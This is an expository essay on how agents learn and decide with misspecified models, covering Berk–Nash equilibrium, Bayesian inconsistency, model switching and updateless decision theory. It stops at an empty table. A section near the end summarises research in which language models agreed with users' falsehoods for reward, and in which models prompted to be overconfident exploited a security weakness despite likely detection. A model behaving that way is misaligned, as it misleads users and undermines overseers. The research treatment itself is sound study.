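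If the worker could not change their effort, it would stay at 1, the believed return would stop at 0.5 and the payoff would remain 1.5. Heidhues and colleagues call such learning self-defeating, because being able to act on what one has learned makes both the belief and the payoff worse. They prove that it occurs whenever the best action rises with the unknown quantity but does not rise with ability, provided the agent starts close enough to the best action. Under some regularity conditions, beliefs converge to the bad steady state with probability one.

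Higher stakes make the result worse. Consider a policymaker whose results equal their own ability, plus the condition of the economy, minus a penalty for a policy that does not suit that condition. Suppose the penalty is roughly k for each unit of mismatch, with k below 1, and the policymaker overrates their ability by 1. They blame the condition of the economy both for the shortfall of 1 and for the penalty that their own bad policy causes:

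error = 1 + k × error, so error = 1 / (1 − k)

With k = 0.5, the policymaker misjudges the condition by 2 and loses 1 per period. With k = 0.9, the error is 10 and the loss is 9. The policymaker here learns less accurately when mistakes do more harm, contrary to what one might expect, because there is a larger loss to explain with the wrong model.

Underconfidence does much less harm. A policymaker who underrates their ability by 1 gets better results than expected and becomes too optimistic about the economy. The resulting mismatch lowers the results, which offsets part of the surprise, so error = 1 − k × error. With k = 0.9, the error is about 0.53 and the loss about 0.47, compared with 9 for the overconfident policymaker. Heidhues and colleagues prove that in this setting an underconfident agent never loses more in the long run than the amount by which it underrates itself.

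An overconfident agent can still end up acting optimally if its error about its own ability is cancelled by an error about something else. Suppose a team's output depends on effort and on the members' total ability. A member who overrates their own ability by 2 will underrate their teammates' ability by 2, get the total right and choose the right effort. Heidhues and colleagues show that long-run behaviour is reliably optimal only when the agent's ability and the unknown quantity (here, the teammates' ability) affect output through a single combination, such as this total.

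There is some laboratory evidence for the harmful case. In *Experimental Evidence on Misguided Learning*, Götte and Kozakiewicz (2022) found that overconfident participants repeatedly chose suboptimal actions, misread the results and became increasingly mistaken about the quantity they were trying to learn.

*Implicit Incentive Provision with Misspecified Learning* (Echenique and Li, 2025) applies the idea to stereotypes. In the model, schools and employers are certain of a false view of a person's ability and learn how productive that person's effort is. If they underrate a student's ability, they credit her good results to effort and assess her more intensively. She then works harder than an equally able student whom they judge correctly. The extra assessment dampens the false belief, and there is only one equilibrium. If they overrate ability, poor results make them assess less, which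 lowers effort and makes them more pessimistic. There may then be several equilibria, and even a small error about ability can lead to a large error about effort.

### When updating misses the best fit

The agents so far reached the best-fitting hypothesis but made bad decisions by acting on it. In large model classes, a Bayesian may never reach that hypothesis. Grünwald and Langford prove this in *Suboptimal Behavior of Bayes and MDL in Classification under Misspecification* for an agent that predicts a yes-or-no label from an infinite list of yes-or-no features. Each of the agent's classifiers uses the value of one feature as its prediction.

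One good classifier is wrong 20% of the time. Suppose 70% of the examples are hard. On a hard example, every other classifier is right or wrong with equal probability, independently of the rest, and on an easy one they are all right, so each is wrong 35% of the time. The agent assumes that the correct classifier makes mistakes at a constant rate, regardless of the features. This is false, because the features indicate which examples are easy. The best-fitting hypothesis is still the good classifier with an error rate of 20%, so an agent that found the best fit would also have found the best classifier on its list.

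After 100 examples, about 70 of them hard, any given bad classifier has made no mistakes with probability 2^(−70). The list is infinite, so one of roughly the first 2^70 bad classifiers has probably made none. If the prior declines slowly, giving the k-th classifier a weight of about 1/k, this classifier starts with a weight of about 2^(−70). The good classifier has made 20 mistakes, so the observed labels have a probability of only about 2^(−72) under it. Ignoring smaller terms, the bad classifier therefore has more posterior weight. After 1,000 examples the exponents are about −700 and −722, and the ratio of their posterior weights is about 4 million to 1.

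As the data accumulate, new lucky classifiers replace the old ones, but each gets 35% of future examples wrong. Grünwald and Langford prove that the full Bayesian prediction, which averages over all the classifiers, does no better in the long run. The Bayesian's error rate can exceed the best available one by as much as 16 percentage points. Giving the good classifier a high prior does not help unless that prior is 1.

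Another learning rule succeeds with the same data and prior. It picks the classifier with the lowest value of

observed error rate + √[ (log(1/prior) + log m) / (2m) ]

where m is the number of examples. In the long run, the good classifier scores about 0.20 and a lucky one about 0.49, all of it from the penalty for its tiny prior. Grünwald and Langford prove that this rule always converges to the best error rate in the class.

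Bayesian updating cannot fail in this way if the list of classifiers is finite or otherwise simple enough. It also converges to the best fit if the model class is convex. An agent could make its class convex by adding every mixture of its members, but the best-fitting mixture may classify worse than the best single classifier, in which case the agent would be worse off for reaching the best fit, as the homeowner was.

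Grünwald and van Ommen (2014), in *Inconsistency of Bayesian Inference for Misspecified Linear Models*, found a similar problem in ordinary regression. They simulated an agent that predicts a number from up to 50 input variables, of which only four matter. In half of the observations, the inputs and the output are all exactly zero. In the rest, the output is noisy. The agent wrongly assumes that every observation has the same amount of noise, but its best-fitting hypothesis still has the correct coefficients.

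Over the first 100 observations, the agent's average squared error was about three times that of the best hypothesis. The agent later recovered, but this took much longer with 100 input variables than with 50. Extra variables made no such difference when the model was correct. Grünwald and van Ommen take this as strong evidence, though not proof, that with unlimited variables the agent would never recover.

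This happens because a Bayesian agent's forecast is an average over many hypotheses and can differ a great deal from each one. In the simulation, the averaged forecast was very confident at the zero points, where it was right. Its logarithmic score (the log of the probability it gave to what happened) was so good there that it outweighed bad predictions elsewhere. As a result, the averaged forecast beat the best single hypothesis on logarithmic score while doing much worse on squared error.

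### Learning more slowly

Grünwald and van Ommen's remedy is to give the data less weight. They raise the likelihood to a power η, the learning rate:

posterior ∝ prior × likelihood^η

With η = 1 this is Bayes' rule. With η = 0 the posterior always equals the prior, which gives the frozen-belief agent. Values in between give an agent that learns more cautiously than a Bayesian.

The Safe Bayesian method chooses η from the data. For each candidate value, it goes through the observations in order. Before each one, it forms the posterior from the earlier observations. It then takes the log loss of each hypothesis on the new observation and averages these losses, weighted by the posterior. (The log loss is minus the logarithmic score.) The method picks the η with the lowest total loss. Because it scores the hypotheses separately, a posterior cannot get a low total loss just because the errors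 of bad hypotheses cancel when their predictions are averaged.

In the main simulation with the wrong model, the method usually chose an η of about 0.4 and predicted far better than standard Bayes. When the model was correct, it predicted only slightly worse than standard Bayes. Choosing η by the usual Bayesian criterion, the probability of the data, did not work because it favours values near 1.

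A lower learning rate helps an agent find the best-fitting hypothesis, but it doesn't help an agent that would make better decisions without that hypothesis. In the homeowner example, a learning rate of η = 0.4 multiplies every change in the log odds by 0.4. The homeowner still comes to favor the low-risk hypothesis and stops insuring, but after about 100 years instead of 40.

For problems like this, Grünwald and van Ommen suggest either building a new model or replacing the likelihood with a measure of what the agent cares about. One works out the action that each hypothesis recommends and then scores the hypothesis by the loss from that action:

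posterior ∝ prior × e^(−η × total loss)

In the flood example, an agent who believes the low-risk hypothesis goes without insurance, which costs 10 a year on average, while one who believes the high-risk hypothesis insures, which costs 1. With η = 0.001, the log odds on the high-risk hypothesis rise by 0.009 a year on average. After 1,000 years the log odds are typically near 9, which is odds of about 8,000 to 1. Learning is slow because floods are rare, but it now leads to the right decision.

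### When fit is a reasonable target

An agent that learns from its losses forms beliefs suited to one decision, and those beliefs can mislead it in another. Suppose someone offers the homeowner a ticket that costs 0.6 and pays 1 if the year is dry. An agent that has learned to trust the high-risk hypothesis values the ticket at 0.7 and buys it, losing about 0.1 on average. An agent that believes the low-risk hypothesis values it at 0.5 and declines.

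The best argument for aiming at fit is that people often form beliefs before they know what they will use them for, and a Bayesian can apply one posterior to any decision that comes up. Grünwald and van Ommen reply that using one posterior for everything amounts to believing that one's model is right in every respect. They would prefer an agent to accept that its beliefs are adequate for only some purposes, and to learn with its purpose in mind.

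For some purposes the guarantee is very strong. The probability that a Bayesian gives to a whole record is at least the prior of any hypothesis times the probability of the record under that hypothesis. Taking logarithms,

agent's total log loss ≤ total log loss of θ + log(1 / prior of θ)

The total log loss of an agent that starts with even odds on two hypotheses therefore never exceeds that of the better one by more than log 2, however long the record or wrong the model. This is what someone compressing data wants, since log loss measures the length of the compressed file. It also suits an investor who divides all their wealth among bets on the outcomes in proportion to their beliefs. At fixed odds, the long-run growth rate of that wealth equals a constant minus the KL divergence, so the best-fitting hypothesis is also the most profitable for this investor.

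The best fit can serve other goals too. In linear regression, the hypothesis with the smallest KL divergence also has the smallest expected squared error in the class. If the agent also learns the noise variance, the best-fitting hypothesis gives the correct average size of its squared errors. An agent that needs only the smallest squared error and a correct estimate of its size can aim for the best fit even though it knows its model is wrong, but it may need a lower learning rate to find that fit.

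None of these guarantees covers the data that other actions would have produced. The overconfident worker ends up at an effort of 0.41, where the model fits the data perfectly, but an effort of 1 would have given a higher payoff. Massari and Newton (2022), in *Rational beliefs when the truth is not an option*, argue that requiring beliefs and actions only to be consistent with each other generally maximises neither fit nor payoff.

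Nyarko's monopolist, for example, would earn slightly more by always charging 2 than it does in equilibrium, and it could predict its sales at that price perfectly. But the demand line that predicts those sales makes 10 look more profitable. A rule that gave some weight to actual earnings could keep the monopolist at the low price. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* (2025) describes later work by Massari and Newton in which maximising a combination of accuracy and payoff can improve both.

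If agents with higher payoffs become more common, those whose models fit better may not be the ones that survive. Massari and Newton conclude that rules that earn more could displace Bayes' rule in a population of misspecified Bayesians. *Which Misspecifications Persist* finds that an equilibrium can withstand the arrival of agents whose model fits the data better if that model leads them to a less profitable action.

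## Whether learners notice that their model is wrong

The agents in the examples so far never ask whether their whole model class might be wrong. Esponda and Pouzo note that economists have started to study which wrong models survive when people can consider alternatives, and how someone who suspects that a model is wrong should act.

### Revising beliefs and replacing the model

Bayes' rule can shift probability between the hypotheses in an agent's model class, but it can't replace the class by giving probability to hypotheses that had none. A very low P(E), the average probability of the evidence under the hypotheses, would be a sign that the whole class is failing, but P(E) cancels out when the agent compares the hypotheses with one another.

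*A Bayesian Foundation for Classical Hypothesis Testing* (Weinstein 2010) illustrates this with coins. An agent certain that a coin is fair must still expect heads with probability one half after 100 heads in a row. An agent that allows for every possible bias avoids this mistake. But if the coin strictly alternates between heads and tails, this agent becomes ever more convinced that it is seeing independent tosses of a fair coin. If its prior had given alternation even one chance in a trillion, the odds would have been about even after 41 tosses.

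A Bayesian could try to include every pattern in its prior from the start, so that it never has to replace anything. Weinstein considers this unmanageable, like making a chess player choose an entire strategy before the first move. The same demand applies to an updateless agent's prior. Ray Solomonoff defined a prior that covers every computable theory, but no computer can calculate it.

### The cost of changing one's mind

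If an agent departs from Bayes' rule, someone can offer it a series of bets, each acceptable when offered, that together lose money whatever happens. This is called a Dutch book. Suppose an agent is certain that a coin is fair, but would switch to a 90% chance of heads if the first five tosses all landed heads. A bookmaker can exploit this with three bets:

| Bet | When the agent accepts it | Five heads, then a head | Five heads, then a tail | Anything else |
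|---|---|---|---|---|
| On the sixth toss | At the start | −$50 | +$50 | 0 |
| On the sixth toss, at new odds | After five heads | +$10 | −$90 | 0 |
| On getting five heads | At the start | +$38.75 | +$38.75 | −$1.25 |
| Total | | −$1.25 | −$1.25 | −$1.25 |

The loss is small because the agent initially gave the change of mind a probability of only 1/32. Weinstein proves that a sure loss cannot exceed the initial probability of a non-Bayesian shift times the most the agent can win or lose on its later bets. Here the limit is $90/32, or about $2.81. If an agent gives a shift a 5% probability and can win or lose at most $100 on later bets, its sure loss is at most $5.

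We can prove this by valuing every bet using the agent's *initial* beliefs. Bets accepted before a shift have an expected value of at least zero. Bets accepted after a shift can lose at most the maximum stake, and only if a shift occurs. The expected loss on the whole series is therefore at most the probability of a shift times the maximum stake. The same bound applies to any guaranteed loss, since a guaranteed loss cannot be larger than the expected loss.

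The bound depends on the total probability of *ever* shifting. Every particular sequence of 100 tosses is extremely unlikely under a fair coin, so an agent that changed its model after any unlikely sequence would be sure to change it. Weinstein's solution is for the agent to commit in advance to a test. For example, an agent that suspects the tosses alternate can decide to abandon the fair-coin model if the next seven tosses also alternate. The old model gives this a probability of 1/128, which the agent counts toward a fixed limit of, say, 5% on the total probability of shifting. It can do this without knowing which other patterns it might come to suspect.

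Occasional shifts thus cost little in consistency, though the bound does not show that the new model is any better than the old one.

### Switching when a rival fits better

Ba (2021), in *Robust Misspecified Models and Paradigm Shifts*, studies an agent with two model classes that acts on one at a time. It updates by Bayes' rule within each class and compares the classes by their Bayes factor:

λ = P(record | rival class) / P(record | current class)

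Each probability is an average over the hypotheses in the class, weighted by their prior. The agent switches to the rival if λ rises above a threshold α, which is greater than 1, and switches back if λ falls below 1/α. A slightly better fit is therefore not enough to cause a switch. Statisticians often treat a Bayes factor of 20 as strong evidence.

In Ba's main example, an artist chooses an effort of 0, 1 or 2. Average sales are (effort + talent) × demand, and an effort of a costs a × (a + 0.5). The true talent is 1 and the true demand is 2, so the best effort is 1. The artist is certain of a wrong value for talent and estimates demand from sales. An effort of 0 looks best if the estimate is below 1.5, 1 if it is between 1.5 and 3.5, and 2 if it is above 3.5.

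| Believed talent | Effort | True average sales | Demand that explains them | Effort this makes optimal |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 4 | 4 | 2 |
| 0 | 2 | 6 | 3 | 1 |
| 2 | 1 | 4 | 1.33 | 0 |
| 2 | 0 | 2 | 1 | 0 |

The underconfident artist keeps moving between efforts of 1 and 2, and no single value of demand explains the sales at both. If the rival class contains the true model, its advantage in explaining the sales grows without limit, so the artist eventually gives up the wrong view of their talent, however high the threshold for switching. The overconfident artist settles at zero effort, where a demand of 1 explains sales perfectly. The artist's payoff is 0.5 lower per period than at the best effort, but the true model predicts those sales no better, so the artist may never switch.

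Whether the overconfident artist keeps the wrong model also depends on the prior. Suppose the artist makes no effort and initially assigned probability p to a demand of 1. Once the evidence has ruled out other values, the wrong model assigns the record p times its true probability. A rival model that contains only the truth assigns the record its true probability, so λ approaches 1/p. With a threshold of 20, the artist abandons the wrong model if p is below 5%.

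If p is larger, the artist may keep the model forever. Under the true process, the ratio of any rival's probability for the record to the true probability averages 1, so by a standard inequality, the chance that λ ever exceeds α is at most 1/(αp). If p is 50% and α is 20, an artist who keeps making no effort has at most a 10% chance of ever switching.

Ba proves that the same condition holds generally. An agent can keep a model class against every possible rival, including the true model, if the agent has a positive chance of settling into a self-confirming equilibrium under it and the prior assigns probability above 1/α to the beliefs that support such equilibria. A narrow wrong model can therefore be harder to displace than a correct one that spreads its prior over many hypotheses. Lowering α makes it easier to abandon a wrong model, but also easier to abandon a correct one after bad luck.

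If a model has no self-confirming equilibrium, even a very similar alternative can displace it. Suppose an agent is certain that a fair coin has a 0.6 chance of heads, then compares that model with one that puts the chance at 0.59. The alternative's log-likelihood is higher by about 0.004 per toss on average, so the likelihood ratio passes a threshold of 20 after roughly 760 tosses. A Berk–Nash equilibrium in which the model fits imperfectly can survive only if the agent restricts the alternatives it considers, for example by comparing a linear model only with other linear models.

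An earlier version of the paper, *Robust Model Misspecification and Paradigm Shifts* (2021), applies the theory to investors. Extreme pessimists stay out of the stock market and never see evidence that they are wrong, while extreme optimists trade and gradually learn about the market. It also shows that an agent who considers an unlimited number of rival models may abandon even the true model, because some rival will fit the data by luck. The main results still hold if the number of rivals is limited and the threshold for switching models is high enough.

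### Competition between models

The artist switches because of fit, and payoffs play no direct role. In Fudenberg and Lanzani's *Which Misspecifications Persist*, models that lead to higher payoffs become more common. Each generation acts on the hypotheses that best fit the previous generation's data. Fudenberg and Lanzani ask whether the old behaviour survives when a few mutants adopt a larger model class.

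The flood example shows how a better model can fail to spread. Suppose everyone considers only the high-risk hypothesis, so they buy insurance for 1 a year. Mutants who also consider the low-risk hypothesis find that it fits the weather records better, so they stop insuring. They then lose 10 a year and therefore remain rare.

A small improvement to the model may also leave the learner's action unchanged. The gambler who thought a coin's chance of heads was either 0.45 or 0.9, when it was really 0.7, ended up betting on tails. A mutant that also considers 0.46 still bets on tails and earns no more. One that adds 0.55 instead bets on heads and wins 70% of the time rather than 30%. Fudenberg and Lanzani prove that every uniformly strict Berk–Nash equilibrium resists small extensions of the model class, because the same action remains best after a small change in beliefs.

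Mutants can make a larger change by dropping an assumption, such as that two variables are independent. They may then choose a better action, or they may overcorrect and do worse than before. Mutants can also change a population without earning more themselves, if holders of the old model learn to do better from the evidence that the mutants' actions produce. But no mutation of this kind can upset a self-confirming equilibrium, because no other model can fit its data better.

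Fudenberg and Lanzani find that when people neglect correlations, their wrong beliefs are easier to dislodge in a noisy environment. Different signals or preferences lead people to take different actions, so a new model is fitted to more varied data and is less likely to overcorrect. They suggest that a closed group of similar people will keep its errors longer.

All these mutants add hypotheses to the old class. *Misspecified learning and evolutionary stability* also considers entrants whose hypotheses do not overlap with the residents', in settings where players affect one another's payoffs. In those settings, a wrong model can spread while a correct one declines. In the paper's example of competing firms, entrants that only add possible demand curves can learn the truth and earn the same as everyone else. If players know one another's strategies, an entrant can displace a correct model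 only if the entrant's model rules out something that the correct model allows.

### Evidence that nobody records

Ba's agent uses its whole record to compare models. Tristan Gagnon-Bartsch, Matthew Rabin and Joshua Schwartzstein, by contrast, assume that people pay attention only to what their current model treats as relevant. People can then realise that their model is wrong only if the events they noticed are implausible under it. As Fudenberg and Lanzani summarise the theory, an agent that misjudges the probability of an event it considers relevant may switch to a model that includes the truth. The theory assumes that actions do not affect outcomes, so evidence against an error can keep arriving whatever people do, but the error can still last because they may not notice that evidence.

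The buyer who ignores adverse selection could fail to notice the mistake. Because the buyer believes that quality is unrelated to price, they have no reason to remember what they paid for each item. Comparing quality at several prices would reveal the connection, but the buyer remembers only the average quality. By contrast, a homeowner who watches only for floods would eventually notice that they come 100 times as often as the low-risk hypothesis predicts.

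Learners may not notice that their model is wrong even when they have the data to show it. For example, a farmer who believes that seedling size doesn't affect the harvest has no reason to compare the two in a table of past results, even though the comparison would show that it does. The farmer would be more likely to notice a summary stating that larger seedlings earn more.

Ignacio Esponda, Emanuel Vespa and Sevgi Yuksel ran a laboratory experiment on base-rate neglect, the tendency to interpret a test result without considering how common the condition is. Participants kept making errors despite long feedback. Fudenberg and Lanzani report that when participants saw evidence they could not explain, they made small adjustments but usually did not reach the correct model. Participants also used the results of one action to predict those of another. Because of this extrapolation, a model that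 fits current data better can lead to a worse choice.

### Agents that doubt their own models

An agent may suspect that its model class is wrong without having a replacement. Lanzani (2025), in *Dynamic Concern for Misspecification*, describes one that keeps updating by Bayes' rule within its class but becomes more cautious when the class fits badly. It values an action a by

V(a) = Σ μ(q) × min over p of [ E_p(payoff) + KL(p ‖ q) / λ ]

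Here μ(q) is the agent's probability for hypothesis q, and p and q are distributions of outcomes after action a. The agent imagines an opponent who can replace q with any other distribution p, but incurs a penalty that grows with the KL divergence between them. The number λ measures the agent's doubt. When λ is near zero, the penalty is very large and the agent maximises expected utility as usual. When λ is large, the agent plans for the worst case.

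In Lanzani's model, the agent sets λ by testing how well its whole class of hypotheses fits the observations, which Bayes' rule does not do. The agent compares the best hypothesis in its class with the best alternative from a much wider set, averages the alternative's log-likelihood advantage over the observations, and divides by a constant c. In the long run, λ approaches the smallest KL divergence from the true distribution to any hypothesis in the class, divided by c.

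In Lanzani's example, a coin lands heads 60% of the time, but the agent considers only two probabilities of heads, 0.4 and 0.9. A correct bet wins 1, a wrong one loses 1, and not betting pays 0. An ordinary Bayesian comes to believe the probability is 0.4, bets on tails and loses 0.2 per toss on average. The divergence of 0.4 from the truth is about 0.081, so with c = 0.1 the doubtful agent's λ approaches 0.81. Solving the formula shows that this agent stops betting once λ exceeds log 1.5, or about 0.41, even though it still believes tails is more likely.

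The actions an agent can settle on depend on how fast its doubt grows. A lenient agent, whose doubt is negligible compared with the average misfit, can settle only on a Berk–Nash equilibrium, as if it had no doubts. A demanding agent might divide the total log-likelihood advantage by the square root of the number of observations instead of the number itself. If its model is even slightly wrong, its doubt grows without limit and it can settle only on the action with the best worst case. For example, if it thought the chance of heads was 0.59 when it was really 0.6, it would eventually stop betting and give up an average gain of 0.2 per toss. With λ based on the average and c = 0.1, its doubt would stay near 0.002 and it would keep betting on heads.

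Lanzani proves that, with a suitable c, the averaging rule comes arbitrarily close to meeting two goals. The agent should earn at least what it could guarantee against any outcome, and it should do nearly as well as possible if its model is nearly right. In some problems, no systematically more lenient or more demanding rule achieves both. The result requires the same hypothesis to fit best whatever the agent does, and the right c varies from problem to problem.

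Doubt can reduce the harm done by a wrong model even if the agent never finds a better one. Suppose a taxpayer can earn 1 or 2, and earning 2 takes effort that is as bad for them as losing 0.4 of income. The average tax rate is 25% on an income of 1 and 50% on an income of 2. Earning 1 is therefore better, since it is worth 0.75 after tax, while earning 2 is worth 0.6 after tax and effort. But the taxpayer thinks the rate is the same at every income. After earning 2 and paying 50%, they expect earning 1 to be worth only 0.5, which is less than 0.6, so they keep working too much.

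In Lanzani's version the tax rate is also noisy, and the taxpayer thinks its variance is 2 when it is 1. The model therefore never fits perfectly, and with c = 0.1 the taxpayer's doubt, λ, settles near 1. Doubt lowers the value of an action by λ/2 times the variance the taxpayer expects in its payoff. Earning 2 has an expected variance of 8, so it is worth about 0.6 − 4 = −3.4. Earning 1 has an expected variance of 2, so it is worth about 0.5 − 1 = −0.5, and the taxpayer chooses this lower income. Lanzani cites research by Alex Rees-Jones and Dmitry Taubinsky in which about 40% of people held beliefs that treated the tax schedule as linear, but 20% fewer acted on them. Doubt is one possible explanation for that gap.

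Doubt can also keep behaviour from settling. In Lanzani's account of monetary policy, a central bank's models explain the results of cautious policy well, so the bank doubts them less and tries a more aggressive policy. The models explain the results of that policy badly, so the bank becomes cautious again.

Formenti applies similar preferences to games in which players see only part of what their opponents do. Each player chooses a best response to a set of conjectures that the feedback cannot contradict, while fearing that all of them are wrong. Unlike in Lanzani's model, this caution does not depend on the player noticing that the conjectures fail. More informative feedback leaves fewer possible steady states. Greater aversion to uncertainty does not consistently enlarge or shrink the set, and a mixed-strategy Nash equilibrium need not be a steady state.

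### Language models

*Epistemic Traps* (Xu, Qu and colleagues, 2026) applies Berk–Nash theory to language models, starting with sycophancy, the tendency to agree with users who are wrong. In the theory, a language model can either agree with a user's mistake or correct it, and each response has its own chance of being rewarded. The language model wrongly assumes that the two chances add up to one, so if agreeing is rewarded 60% of the time, it estimates that correcting would be rewarded 40% of the time.

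If it agrees in a share s of cases, the best-fitting value for the chance that agreeing is rewarded is

θ = s × p_A + (1 − s) × (1 − p_C)

where p_A and p_C are the true chances for agreeing and correcting. The model prefers to agree when θ is above one half. With p_A = 0.6 and p_C = 0.9, correcting is clearly better, but a model that always agrees has θ = 0.6 and continues to agree. It would change only if it had agreed in less than 80% of cases. For honesty to be the only possible long-run behaviour, correcting must be rewarded more than half the time *and* agreeing less than half.

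Xu and colleagues tested this on six models, including Qwen2.5-72B, DeepSeek-V3.2-Exp and GPT-5 Nano. The user stated a falsehood, such as that the Earth is flat, and the model chose whether to agree or correct the user. The researchers prompted the model to maximise a user satisfaction score of 0 or 1 and showed it its last ten choices and scores. They did ten runs of 50 steps at each point on a 10 × 10 grid of reward probabilities, and measured behaviour over roughly the last ten steps.

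| Reward for agreeing | Reward for correcting | Prediction of the theory | Observed behaviour |
|---|---|---|---|
| Usually | Rarely | Agrees | Agreed almost always |
| Rarely | Usually | Corrects | Agreed almost never |
| Usually | Usually | Either can last | Varied widely between runs |
| Rarely | Rarely | Alternates | Switched most often |

The results match the predictions, but they don't show that the models made the assumed mistake. The experiment recorded only choices, not whether the models treated the two chances as adding up to one. An agent that has no beliefs, and only repeats rewarded actions and changes after failures, would also switch most when both rewards are rare. A learner can also get stuck on agreeing without a wrong model class. If it could represent both chances separately, it might still agree, get rewarded 60% of the time, guess that correcting is rewarded 50% of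 the time, and never try correcting. Xu and colleagues compare their theory with an agent that already knows the true chances, so the comparison does not distinguish a wrong model class from too little exploration.

The paper extends the theory to hallucination by relabelling the two actions as a fluent falsehood and a plain truth. Its experiment used only the task with mistaken users, so it provides only indirect evidence about hallucination.

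A second experiment tested deception. The models could report a security weakness for a guaranteed 10 points or exploit it, gaining 100 points if undetected and losing 100 if caught. Exploiting has the higher expected score only if the chance of being caught is below 45%. The researchers varied this chance from 0 to 100% and gave each model one of three prompts. An "overconfident" model was told that the risk was under 10% and that it rarely updated this belief, even after failures. It exploited the weakness nearly every time, even when detection was almost certain. A "pessimistic" model was told that the risk was above 90% and that safety was its highest priority. It almost never exploited the weakness, even when there was no risk. A third model was told to estimate the risk from experience but keep its estimate between 10% and 60%. It exploited less as the risk rose, but often did not stop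 completely above 45%.

In this experiment, the prompts specified the beliefs that the theory was meant to explain, and one prompt also specified a priority. The experiment shows that these models can follow an instruction to hold a belief despite repeated evidence against that belief. It does not show that training gives models such beliefs, or that they would keep them without the instruction. Neither experiment changed the models' weights. The models learned only from the ten most recent results in the prompt, and Xu and colleagues treat this as an approximation to Bayesian updating.

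Xu and colleagues conclude that developers should shape a model's beliefs so that it cannot represent the optimism that would make deception look worthwhile. In their theory, this prevents deception whatever the true risk, because the model cannot learn that the risk is low. Its safety therefore depends on the designers having chosen the right error.

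## When a fixed evaluation prior still produces learning

An updateless agent ranks its policies by one prior for ever, so it may seem unable to learn. In most ordinary problems, however, it does exactly what an updating agent with the same prior would do. Arbital's *Updateless decision theories*, a short entry on an explanatory website, notes that the two approaches yield identical policies in normal problems, and may differ when the environment responds to predictions of the agent's behaviour. The agreement rests on three premises:

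1. The payoff in each course of events depends only on the actions the agent takes in it, so there are no cross-branch payoffs.
2. The agent's prior gives positive probability to the history the agent has observed.
3. The agent's utility function is the same before and after the observations.

If all three hold, then after each such history the policy that ranks highest in advance prescribes what a forward-looking updating agent would do. A forward-looking agent considers what it will learn from its actions as well as their immediate payoff.

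### Grouping expected utility by history

Take a history h, made up of actions a_1, …, a_t and observations y_1, …, y_t. If hypothesis θ is true and the agent takes those actions, the observations have probability

L_θ(h) = q_θ(y_1 | a_1) × … × q_θ(y_t | a_t)

Let μ_0(θ) be the prior probability of θ, and let V_θ(π, h) be the expected utility of following policy π from h onwards if θ is true. The expected utility of any policy that can lead to h then has two parts:

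EU(π) = Σ μ_0(θ) × L_θ(h) × V_θ(π, h) + contribution of all courses of events that do not pass through h

The sum runs over the hypotheses. By the first premise, the second part does not depend on what the policy prescribes after h. To find the best instructions for h, the agent therefore only has to maximise the first part, in which each hypothesis has the weight μ_0(θ) × L_θ(h). This is prior times likelihood, the numerator of Bayes' rule. Dividing it by its total over all hypotheses, P(h), gives the posterior μ(θ | h), so

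first part = P(h) × Σ μ(θ | h) × V_θ(π, h)

P(h) is positive by the second premise, and the agent's actions after h cannot change it, so it does not affect the ranking. An updating agent at h maximises the remaining sum, provided its utility function is unchanged. The updateless agent in effect uses an unnormalised posterior.

In the earlier coin bets, for example, the agent gives the 0.6 coin a prior probability of 55% and the 0.4 coin 45%, sees one toss and bets on the next.

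| First toss | Weight of the 0.6 coin | Weight of the 0.4 coin | Betting heads adds | Betting tails adds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Heads | 0.33 | 0.18 | 0.27 | 0.24 |
| Tails | 0.22 | 0.27 | 0.24 | 0.25 |

After tails, an updating agent would divide the two weights, 0.25 and 0.24, by their total of 0.49. The updateless agent doesn't need to, because dividing both weights by the same number doesn't change which is larger. Both agents have a 52% chance of winning when they take the better bet in each row.

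Dai gives a similar example in *Towards a New Decision Theory*. An agent draws balls from an urn of five red and five white, stating a probability of red before each draw. Its score is the logarithm of the probability it gave to the colour drawn. Dai's algorithm looks for the function from histories to predictions with the best average score over all possible orders of draws. That function always states the share of red among the remaining balls.

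To see why, note that the colours can appear in 252 equally likely orders. Of the 126 that begin with red, 56 continue with red and 70 with white. A prediction of p after a first red ball therefore contributes

56 × log p + 70 × log(1 − p)

to the total, which is highest at p = 56/126 = 4/9. Four of the nine remaining balls are indeed red. The 126 orders that begin with white never produce this history, so the algorithm can ignore them without setting their probability to zero.

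The argument also applies to gathering evidence. A commenter on Abram Demski's post *In defense of open minded UDT* (updateless decision theory) imagines two envelopes, one with $100 inside and one that costs $10,000 to open. A long calculation would show which is which. An updateless agent with enough time does the calculation and opens the one with the $100. If it doesn't have time, it opens neither, because picking one at random would lose $4,950 on average.

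### With a wrong model class

The derivation does not require the model class to contain the truth. Esponda and colleagues proved that beliefs concentrate on nearly best-fitting hypotheses whatever policy the agent follows, for any prior that gives weight to every part of the model class. Even if an updateless agent never calculates a posterior, the same hypotheses come to dominate the weights μ_0(θ) × L_θ(h) it uses to compare continuations. It therefore shows the same partial correction as an updating agent.

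Esponda and Pouzo's result about the steady states of patient agents also applies to an updateless agent under the three premises, because the agent then takes the same actions as a forward-looking updating agent. If its action frequencies converge and weak identification holds, the limiting frequencies are a Berk–Nash equilibrium.

The updateless agent also makes the updating agent's mistakes. In the flood example, an updateless homeowner decides at the start to insure until the odds on low risk pass 10 to 1, and then stop. This policy is better than always insuring when judged by the prior, because the prior gives all its probability to the two hypotheses. In the long run the homeowner goes without insurance, just as the updating homeowner did.

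### Three monopolists

We can use Nyarko's monopolist to measure how much learning gains or loses compared with never learning. The monopolist actually earns 68 at a price of 2 and 20 at a price of 10, but considers only demand lines α − β × price with α from 33 to 40 and β from 3 to 3.5. On any such line, the high price earns more than the low price if α is greater than 12β.

If the monopolist learns, it ends up at the equilibrium frequency of 1/36 and earns about 66.7 on average. The earlier calculation assumed that it cares only about current revenue, but a patient monopolist ends up at the same frequency. Once its beliefs concentrate on a single line, it expects to learn nothing from experiments, so it chooses the price that earns more now. Several lines fit equally well only when it has almost always charged 10. All those lines imply that 2 earns more, and charging 2 would also help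 to tell them apart, so a patient monopolist switches to 2, as an impatient one would. The convergence result of Esponda and colleagues allows for agents that discount the future, so it applies here.

Now suppose the monopolist never updates its beliefs. If its prior is uniform over the permitted lines, the average line has α = 36.5 and β = 3.25. The monopolist expects to earn 60 at the low price and 40 at the high one, so it charges 2 forever and earns 68 per period. But if its average line has α = 39 and β = 3.05, it expects 65.8 at the low price and 85 at the high one, so it charges 10 forever and earns 20 per period, even though it sells only 2 units per period instead of the 8.5 it expected.

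The third monopolist is updateless. Demand in one course of events does not depend on what the firm would have charged in another, so the first premise holds. In each period, this monopolist charges the same price as a forward-looking learner with the same prior, discount rate and tie-breaking rule.

| Monopolist | Prior over demand lines | Long-run behaviour | Average revenue |
|---|---|---|---|
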